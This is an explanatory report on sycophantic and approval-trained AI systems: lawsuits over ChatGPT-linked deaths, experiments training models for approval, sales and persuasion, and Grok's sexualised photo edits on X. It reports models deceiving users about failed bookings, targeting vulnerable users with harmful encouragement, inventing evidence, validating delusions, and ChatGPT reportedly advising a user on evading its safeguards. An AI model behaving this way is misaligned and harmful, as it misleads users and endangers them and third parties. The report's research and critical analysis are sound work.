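Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The count includes only cases that reporters could find, so it doesn't show how common such crises are.

From a sample of conversations after it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* uses OpenAI's data to give a figure of about three million people a week, which must include other signs of distress.

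These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some users would have been psychotic or manic even without it, and some may have found it helpful. The sample also dates from after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, so it doesn't measure conditions under HH or GG. To estimate the effect of sycophancy, OpenAI would have to compare similar users who talked to versions of ChatGPT that were more or less flattering. Outsiders can't do this, but OpenAI probably could with its own records.

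There was already some reason to doubt that frequent use was a good sign. In late 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often, so the result doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes. Still, a rise in daily use could include people who are getting worse.

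### Lawsuits by users and their families

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide and "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place". OpenAI has since acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of knowingly releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". The published accounts of HH support part of this claim, but HH was an update released almost a year after GPT-4o.

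The San Francisco Superior Court is handling many of these cases together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the families, expects three suits it announced in October 2026 to join them. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide, and the other two concern adults who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

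State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida on 1 June 2026. Florida accuses the company of deceptive practices and wants Altman held personally liable, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. The states cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them talking and make them dependent. A state that sues over deception mainly has to show that OpenAI misled the public, which may be easier than proving why a particular person died.

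### People who never used ChatGPT

Suzanne Adams, 83, lived in Connecticut with her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed her and then himself in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025).

Adams's case shows most clearly how an approval signal could harm a third party. According to the lawsuits, ChatGPT agreed with Soelberg that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him. If so, each reply that pleased him put her in more danger. Unlike a dissatisfied user, Adams could not switch to another chatbot. The killing came more than three months after OpenAI withdrew HH, so that version can't be the whole explanation.

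Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause that suit because of the similar one in state court, but he refused on 13 April 2026. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death is a different question from whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. He did not rule on either question. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that both suits include claims of negligence, or failing to take reasonable care, and of strict liability, which would make OpenAI responsible even if it had taken reasonable care.

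The largest group of third-party cases comes from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, and she opened another. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

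Families of victims of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting filed seven suits against OpenAI in April. They allege that the company was negligent in not reporting an account it had flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", and that ChatGPT was dangerously defective (Michigan Public, 2026). In September, staff and students from the school filed 30 more suits (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province then sued as well, and its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

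The claim about the unreported account concerns what OpenAI did after its own checks had found a dangerous user, which has little to do with reward signals. The claim about the product is closer to sycophancy. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes articles in the magazine Mother Jones, based partly on unnamed sources. According to these articles, ChatGPT called a gun accessory the shooter had made "super cute" and advised her on getting around ChatGPT's safeguards.

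Readers should soon be able to check those articles against the chat logs. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep all the logs sealed and ordered the release of all but the conversations about weapons and explosives on 8 December. She wrote that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

The attacker in a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 had also used ChatGPT. Florida prosecutors are investigating whether the chatbot advised him and have extended the inquiry to a 2026 killing at the University of South Florida. In November 2026, Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reported a suit alleging that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and helped her plan to murder him.

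### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's arguments vary from case to case. In the Florida State University shooting case, it says it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Faegre Drinker reported that OpenAI has also said ChatGPT gave the attacker only factual answers. The widow of one victim has told the court that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

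In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI can hardly say that it knew nothing about the user, because it had banned her. It has asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the shooting involves the province's policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. This argument concerns where to hold the trial, but it also suggests how OpenAI might later argue that others share the blame.

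A duty to report dangerous users would also cause harm. If OpenAI told the police about everyone who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, it would report more than half a million people, most of whom would never hurt anyone. Some would stop asking for help. A narrower rule, such as one requiring a report only when the company bans someone for planning violence, would avoid most of this harm. OpenAI had already judged Van Rootselaar's conversations serious enough for a ban, so such a rule might well have covered her.

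### Why causation is hard to prove

A family seeking damages for a death generally has to show that the death would not have happened without the company's failing. Soelberg's estate alleges this, but its complaint also describes his divorce and alcohol abuse. Courthouse News quotes the estate's statement that ChatGPT built "a delusional world that Mr. Soelberg was more than ready to believe". OpenAI could argue that he would have become violent anyway. The estate could reply that he was the kind of vulnerable user whom constant agreement put at risk. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking may make up 5% to 15% of the population, so OpenAI should have expected many such users.

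Statistics alone can't show whether a chatbot's design caused a particular death. Suppose a million vulnerable people use a chatbot for a year. Ten of them would kill someone whatever the chatbot wrote, and a flattering design raises the number to 15. The design caused five deaths, but nobody can tell which five. Each victim's family can show only a one-in-three chance that the design caused the death, while civil courts in the US usually require more than one in two. All 15 families would lose, and the company would pay nothing for the five deaths it caused. If the design had raised the number to 25, each family could show a 60% chance, and the company might have to pay for all 25 deaths, including the ten it did not cause.

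Chat logs can help show what happened in a particular case. If a man first describes his mother as an enemy after the chatbot suggests it, his family has much better evidence than if he already believed it when the conversation began. But even a complete log doesn't show how he would have reacted to a more candid answer.

The attacker's account was banned, but not reported to police, about eight months before the Tumbler Ridge attack. The plaintiffs will probably have to show that a report in June 2025 would have led police to take some action, such as searching for guns, that would still have been effective the following February. For the design claim, they will have to show that a safer ChatGPT would have discouraged the attacker or refused to help her.

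### What OpenAI has changed since

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when bad advice disappoints people within a few weeks. It helps much less when someone depends on the chatbot's agreement and stays satisfied for months, and it still leaves out the effects on third parties.

GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, validated users less than GPT-4o did and pushed back against delusional thinking, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An October update was meant to help it recognise users in distress and calm the conversation. ChatGPT also began suggesting breaks in long sessions. OpenAI started searching conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm, and parents can now get alerts if their children indicate that they plan to kill or harm themselves.

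Outside tests support the claim that GPT-5 was safer. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025 and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. It still failed to notice harmful patterns developing over a long conversation, a serious weakness because many of the lawsuits describe months of use. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI also found a significant improvement in simulated crises, though GPT-5 handled feelings of addiction to chatbots poorly.

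These tests examined conversations about mental health, so they are only indirect evidence on sycophancy. A model can respond well to a person in crisis and still praise a bad business plan. The tests also don't cover the models that OpenAI has released since 2025. The next section describes controlled experiments on other models that measure sycophancy more directly.

Some users found GPT-5 cold and missed the friendlier GPT-4o. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company began letting users choose a warmer personality. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

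## Experiments that train models for approval, sales and votes

OpenAI changed several parts of ChatGPT at once in April 2025, so outsiders can't tell how much of the resulting flattery came from rewarding thumbs-up ratings. Researchers can isolate that cause in experiments by training copies of a model that differ only in what training rewards. They can also randomly assign people to receive agreeable or critical answers and compare what those people do next.

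### How flattering advice affects a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The study first appeared in 2025 and later in *Science*.

The researchers also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who behaved badly. Readers had found the author in the wrong every time, but the models sided with the author in 51% of cases. One author had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. According to The Decoder, the top human answer explained that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the author's intention to clean up "commendable".

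A second test doesn't rely on the verdicts of Reddit readers, who can also be wrong. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. In those cases, the models' answers depended on who was asking rather than on what had happened.

Some of what researchers count as flattery may be good manners. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) found that answers rated as more socially sycophantic were also more receptive, a quality that helps people talk across disagreements. This objection applies most to measures that count warm or validating language. Cheng and colleagues counted explicit endorsements of the user's conduct, so they would not have counted a kind answer that disapproved of it.

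Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the US to measure the effect on people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where Reddit readers had found them in the wrong, then read one reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. In each experiment, some participants got answers that endorsed their conduct and others got answers that disapproved of it. The table compares the two groups' average ratings on seven-point scales.

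| Effect of endorsement compared with disapproval | Imagined quarrels | Real quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the answers' quality | 9% to 15% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the agreeable chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. When they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read critical answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreeable ones. At those rates, agreeable answers would leave 25 more people in every 100 such quarrels without an apology or admission of fault.

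This is an externality because the person waiting for the apology did not choose the chatbot and can't rate it. The user may also lose a friend, but has some say in whether to ask for advice. The agreeable answers mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the result. Giving the chatbot a more neutral tone or telling participants that an AI had written the answer did not reduce the effect on their judgment.

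The comparison had no neutral group because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval, so some of the difference may come from critical answers making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues write in their 2025 preprint that they deliberately asked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts in the live chats. Nobody established who was right, so some participants may have become willing to apologise for things that weren't their fault.

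The researchers also set the chatbot's behaviour themselves. Their experiments show that agreement earns better ratings, but don't show what happens when a developer trains a model on those ratings.

### Models that compete for buyers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that would win over an audience. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different biographies, who each chose the message they preferred, and training made the model more likely to write messages like the winner. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

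The models were instructed to stay truthful. After they were trained, GPT-4o compared their messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories with the original facts. The table gives the results for text feedback. A trained model that was as persuasive as its untrained version would win 50% of contests against it.

| Arena and model | Contests won against untrained version | Problem measured | Rate before training | Rate after training |
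|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description named no material. The seller gains from a made-up claim like this, while the buyer gets a different case from the one advertised and an honest competitor may lose a sale. False campaign messages can affect even people who never read them, because everyone has to live with the election result.

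El and Zou's headline figures make the pattern look stronger than it is. El and Zou report a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, or about three more false posts in every hundred. They also pair a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in election disinformation, but the gain was Llama's and the rise was Qwen's. The sales result for Llama is especially weak, because in two of GPT-4o's three checks of the pitches, the rate of misrepresentation was the same before and after training.

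The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is much clearer, since all three checks gave similar results. But Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter as its posts became more popular, so competition doesn't always make a model less truthful. The researchers repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and education rather than by biographies. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

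### Vulnerable users as a target

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked the model to book tickets, but the booking software failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the model reported it. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

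Other simulated users wanted to take drugs, steal or commit violence, and rewarded answers that encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging them.

The researchers then changed the users in these conversations so that only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from their descriptions, even when the descriptions did not call them gullible. It gave them harmful encouragement and continued to advise everyone else properly.

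Average results can hide this kind of harm. If 2% of users are susceptible, a developer who reads 100 random conversations will find only about two that involve them. An A/B test would show higher average ratings, because the susceptible users rate the model higher and nobody else rates it lower. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also did not detect the problem, because the model scored about the same after training with this mix of users as it had before.

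Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harm, and they call one of their settings unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that training can single out such users if they exist, but not how many there are. Testing this on real people would mean encouraging some of them to hurt themselves or others. The estimates of distress among ChatGPT users suggest that some users are vulnerable, but they don't show how those users rate answers.

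### What happens with real people

Meta has tested an approval signal on the public. Users of its chatbot can leave a heart, called a Love Reaction, on a message, and about one message in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward signal to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to that signal, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three versions gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3.

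Meta compared the versions in a live A/B test, with at least a million user messages for each. Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one. In automated tests, both versions trained on hearts scored worse on helpfulness and safety than the one trained without them, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The chatbot's tone became more "positive and bubbly". Too much weight on hearts could also make it end messages with repetitive lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

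This experiment is the closest match to OpenAI's update, and it is better evidence about cause because only one weight changed. Meta had chosen hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. Refusals also tended to score lower on this signal, even when refusing was right. The researchers recommended combining it with separate checks on safety and accuracy. A developer that now uses such a signal without those checks could reasonably foresee the side effects.

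The Meta test measured reactions and automated scores, but not what users did after a conversation. El and Zou's test with real people has a similar limit. In 56.2% of 925 comparisons, people said the trained Llama's product description would make them more likely to buy. The rate among simulated customers was 55.9%, so the simulation predicted people's preferences well. But nobody bought anything or found out later that a description was false. Real customers can return a product or warn others, which might make deception less profitable than it was in the simulation.

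A single conversation with an AI model can affect the political opinions people report a month later. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults discuss politics with AI models. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the immediate change in their opinions.

The researchers also built a reward signal that predicted how far each reply would move a person's opinion, and used it to pick the reply predicted to be the most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. With open Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion weights, this moved opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. For commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively, the average gain in persuasion was only 0.6 points.

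*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes 12 models that ran simulated businesses and emailed one another. Nobody had trained them specifically to sell, but 12.6% of their 2,583 emails were misleading or otherwise improper, mostly because of false factual claims. More capable models were no more honest than the others. Since some false claims appear without any reward for sales, experiments that train models to sell need to compare them with versions without that training.

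### Invented evidence in a simulated court

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) found a much larger effect than El and Zou had. The researchers used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. A small Qwen model acted as prosecutor and had three turns to persuade another AI model, the juror, to convict. The prosecutor was supposed to use only a fixed list of evidence, so they could identify anything it invented.

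Training rewarded the prosecutor for changing the juror's mind, with a small bonus for writing in the right format. When the juror initially put the chance of conviction at 10%, the smaller prosecutor raised that estimate by 49 percentage points before training and 86 afterwards. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. In a real court, those claims would harm the defendant. The trained models also invented more claims when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not been trained for.

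Honest tactics such as logical argument also tended to persuade the juror. But the reward was the same whether a tactic was honest or dishonest, so training increased the use of any tactic that persuaded the juror.

It is less clear that inventing facts helps to persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. They found that persuasive models mainly made more factual claims, and that accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. If false claims are only a by-product of making more claims, a developer could remove many of them without losing much persuasive power. Wei's simulated juror had no other source of information, which may have made invention more effective than it would be with people who can check what they are told.

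### Flattery that comes from example answers

Many researchers had blamed sycophancy on training with raters' preferences, which comes after training on example answers. The main counter-evidence appeared in November 2026 in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, by Yang, Zehr and colleagues. They ran three sycophancy tests on each of three small open models whose developers had published copies from each stage of training, which made nine comparisons.

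Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. On a test of personal advice, the average rate of sycophantic behaviour rose from 41–53% after pre-training to 75–84% after the models had learned from example answers. On a test where users objected to correct answers, all three models abandoned those answers most often before they had seen any example answers.

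This weakens the excuse that developers are only giving users what they want. Developers also choose the example answers, and Yang and colleagues found that these contained some of the most sycophantic material. Preferences may still have contributed indirectly, because larger commercial models that had themselves been trained on preferences wrote many of the examples. In all three models' preference data, the favoured answers were also more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones.

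The finding is compatible with Meta's test because Yang and colleagues studied the ordinary training of three models, while Meta added a direct reward for users' approval and measured the change. Rewarding approval can make a chatbot more flattering, but removing that reward won't necessarily make it candid.

### Which remedies worked

Williams et al. and Wei et al. both tried to keep the benefits of their training without the harm. In the table, "improper tactics" are the dishonest or coercive methods that Wei et al. counted, such as inventing evidence or pressing the juror to change its belief. Each range covers their two main models.

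| Remedy | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mix safety examples into training, up to 75% of the data | Williams and colleagues | Little reduction in harmful behaviour |
| Remove conversations that another AI model judged harmful | Williams and colleagues | Helped in some settings and backfired in others |
| Explain which tactics are acceptable | Wei and colleagues | 6% to 14% fewer improper tactics at first, but the effect faded during training |
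| Train first on honest examples from a stronger model | Wei and colleagues | 16% to 45% fewer at first, but the effect weakened during training |
| Deduct reward for each improper tactic | Wei and colleagues | 55% to 57% fewer |
| Combine deductions with honest examples | Wei and colleagues | 60% to 72% fewer |
| Train the model to recognise invented evidence | Wei and colleagues | Nearly perfect recognition, but almost no change in tactics |

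Some of the failures would be hard for a developer to notice. Safety examples improved the Williams model's scores on standard tests but left most of the harmful behaviour in place. Filtering stopped the booking model from falsely claiming success, but the model then began to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A customer would probably discover a missing ticket eventually, but might never suspect that the weather advice hid a software fault.

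Deducting reward worked best because it changed what the models were trained to maximise, but it limited how persuasive they became. With deductions alone, the shift in the juror's belief grew by about a quarter during training. Without them, it grew by about three-quarters for the smaller model and more than doubled for the larger one. A company selling a persuasive model would bear the loss of persuasiveness, while most of the benefit would go to the people the model no longer misled.

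Even the 72% figure may be too optimistic. The same AI model decided when to deduct reward and later counted the improper tactics, so some of the apparent improvement may come from tactics it failed to recognise. The deductions reduced coercive tactics more than dishonest ones. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model trained or adjusted to be less sycophantic may also fail to revise its answers when users are right.

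Developers can also block some kinds of training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, its safeguards blocked the election task. El and Zou found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement. They trained Qwen and Llama for all three tasks, and no company could have stopped them because anyone can download those models.

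## Grok's image editing on X

OpenAI could block El and Zou's election task because the training ran on its own servers. xAI had the same kind of control over Grok's image generator. Yet in the days around New Year 2026, Grok altered photographs of women and children, usually at strangers' request, to show them in bikinis or sexual poses, and posted the results on the social network X. Leaving X would not have protected the people pictured, because anyone with a copy of a photograph could upload it.

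Elon Musk controls both xAI and X. They were sister companies at the time, and his rocket company, SpaceX, became their parent in February 2026.

### How photo editing came to X

The most detailed official account is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). People could use Grok inside X, in a separate app and website, or by writing to the @Grok account. Pictures that @Grok made in a public thread were public by default, while those made inside X or in the app stayed private unless the user shared them.

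xAI added image generation to @Grok in March 2025 and photo editing about a month later. In July it switched to a model called Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a person's face recognisable in an edited picture. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could edit the picture and then download it or post it on X.

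X and xAI told the commissioner that they learned on 28 December that people were using Grok to make sexual images without consent. The same day, the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls who looked between 12 and 16.

On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that interest then rose sharply. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days.

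Musk's post and the sight of other people's results in public threads probably contributed more to that increase than the new button did. The button was already available for most of the nine quieter days, so it can't fully explain the increase. It also sent users to Grok's website, whereas the 4.4 million images came from the @Grok account, which had offered photo editing since the spring.

### What X restricted and what it left open

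On 8 January X limited Grok's image creation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Critics accused the company of charging for abuse instead of stopping it. A fee discourages casual misuse, and a payment record may make a user easier to trace, but the fee goes to X rather than to the person pictured.

About a week later, on 14 January according to The Independent, X announced a second restriction, under which @Grok would no longer make images of real people in bikinis or other revealing clothes. Afterwards, @Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

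AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported that 53% of more than 20,000 Grok images showed people in minimal clothing. That share fell quickly, to close to 10% in the nonprofit's samples from 13 and 14 January. Much of the fall must have happened before the second restriction could have had much effect.

Neither restriction solved the problem in Grok's separate app and website. Conger and colleagues found in late January that users could still generate sexual content privately there. X had promised to block revealing pictures of real people only where they were illegal, and xAI was to do the same in the app. When Washington Post reporters checked after the announcement, US users could still make such pictures in the app.

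In June 2026 the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes, realistic AI-made images of real people, still accessible on Grok's website. They showed celebrities and a US politician who had not consented, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also reports that Reuters found Grok still made sexualised images when users said the person had not agreed.

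A private picture humiliates fewer people at once, but its maker can still send it to the victim's classmates or use it for blackmail, and the victim may not learn of it until then. Private pictures are also much harder to count. When the Canadian commissioner asked how many harmful deepfakes the separate Grok app and website had produced, xAI replied that it had no reliable way to tell.

### How researchers counted the images

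The larger of the two main estimates comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), CCDH used AI to help classify the sample. It multiplied each kind of image's share of the sample by the total number posted. The table uses the figures in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

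| Kind of image | Number in the sample | Share of the sample | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised, adults and children | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 |
| Sexualised, probably showing children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 |

Each image in the sample represents about 231 posted images, so the totals are less precise than they look. Sampling error could shift the total for all sexualised images by about 30,000 either way, which hardly matters. The estimate for children rests on only 101 images, and sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

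Classification mistakes could affect the estimate more than chance. If CCDH had wrongly counted one in every thousand of the other images as showing a sexualised child, about 20 of the 101 images it counted would be errors, and the estimate would fall to around 19,000. If it had missed some children who looked older, the true figure would be higher.

CCDH defined sexualised images broadly, including sexual poses and fluids as well as people in underwear or swimwear. If an adult asked Grok to edit a photograph of herself to place her on a beach, the result could therefore count. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the requests, and did not establish whether anyone had consented. The three million figure is an estimate of sexualised images, and the number made without consent is unknown.

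Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One AI model picked out images containing women, and another judged whether they were sexual. The reporters then checked a selection by eye. They concluded that at least 1.8 million (41%) of the 4.4 million images posted from 31 December to 8 January were probably sexualised images of women, and called this estimate conservative.

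The New York Times and CCDH results differ partly because the Times left out men. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal clothing in its sample appeared to be women. If the same was true of CCDH's sexualised images, leaving out men would reduce its 65% to about 53%, closing half the gap. Different software, definitions and dates could account for the rest.

AI Forensics found that 2% of the images it analyzed showed someone who looked 18 or younger, four times CCDH's share. But that figure included 18-year-olds, who are adults, and young people in any kind of clothing. The Canadian commissioner took no position on the exact numbers. He concluded, partly because the companies did not deny it, that sexual images of children and non-consenting adults were present on the platforms.

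Conger and colleagues report that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the biggest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. Even by the lower estimate, Grok posted over four times that many sexualised images of women on an average day, though the comparison is rough because videos take more work to make than pictures.

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Some images remained available at their direct web addresses after X removed the posts.

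### What the companies knew

Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some anonymously, and obtained internal documents for their Washington Post investigation, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. Two people told them that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, and that these images might be illegal.

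The warnings described something that was already happening. One person who worked with Grok's image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone from spring 2025 onwards, and estimated, from impression rather than measurement, that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Users had also complained publicly, and one post in June 2025 drew more than 27 million views.

X's existing filters were a poor defence because they relied mainly on lists of known child sexual abuse images, which can't include a picture Grok has just made.

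For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three members, according to two of the Post's sources, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. xAI's team dealt with major dangers such as cyberweapons, so people outside it may have worked on image abuse. A small group of senior leaders handled much of the other safety work, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving. X's safety staff struggled to find out which xAI team to contact with concerns.

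EU law requires very large platforms, including X, to assess the risks of their services every year. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) examined X's three reports and found that none assessed Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform as a "low risk item".

This is good evidence that managers at X had been warned about this kind of harm before December. It is weaker evidence that whoever approved the new button at xAI had been warned, because the Post's account doesn't show that the warnings reached them.

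X and xAI say they knew of the problem by 28 December. CCDH's sample begins on 29 December, so all of its estimated three million images date from after that point. X did not limit the tool until 8 January. A reliable filter may take longer than a few days to build, but X could have switched off image editing in the meantime. By comparison, OpenAI started to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update four days after the release began.

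### The push for more users

Grok had long trailed ChatGPT by dozens of places in Apple's ranking of free apps. After Musk left his US government post in May 2025, he spent much of his time at xAI. He promoted a new measure of success in meeting after meeting, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people talked to the chatbot.

Like thumbs-up ratings, active seconds leave out the effects on everyone except the user. If a man spends ten minutes using Grok to undress his colleague in photos, the total rises by 600 seconds, however much distress this causes the colleague.

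xAI also became more willing to use sexual content to attract people. It had once advised staff to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's output, so that the chatbot would not learn to produce it. By summer 2025 it had relaxed that rule, and it had already asked staff to sign the waiver about disturbing content. It released a flirtatious animated companion called Ani, with instructions to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". The Post obtained and verified these instructions.

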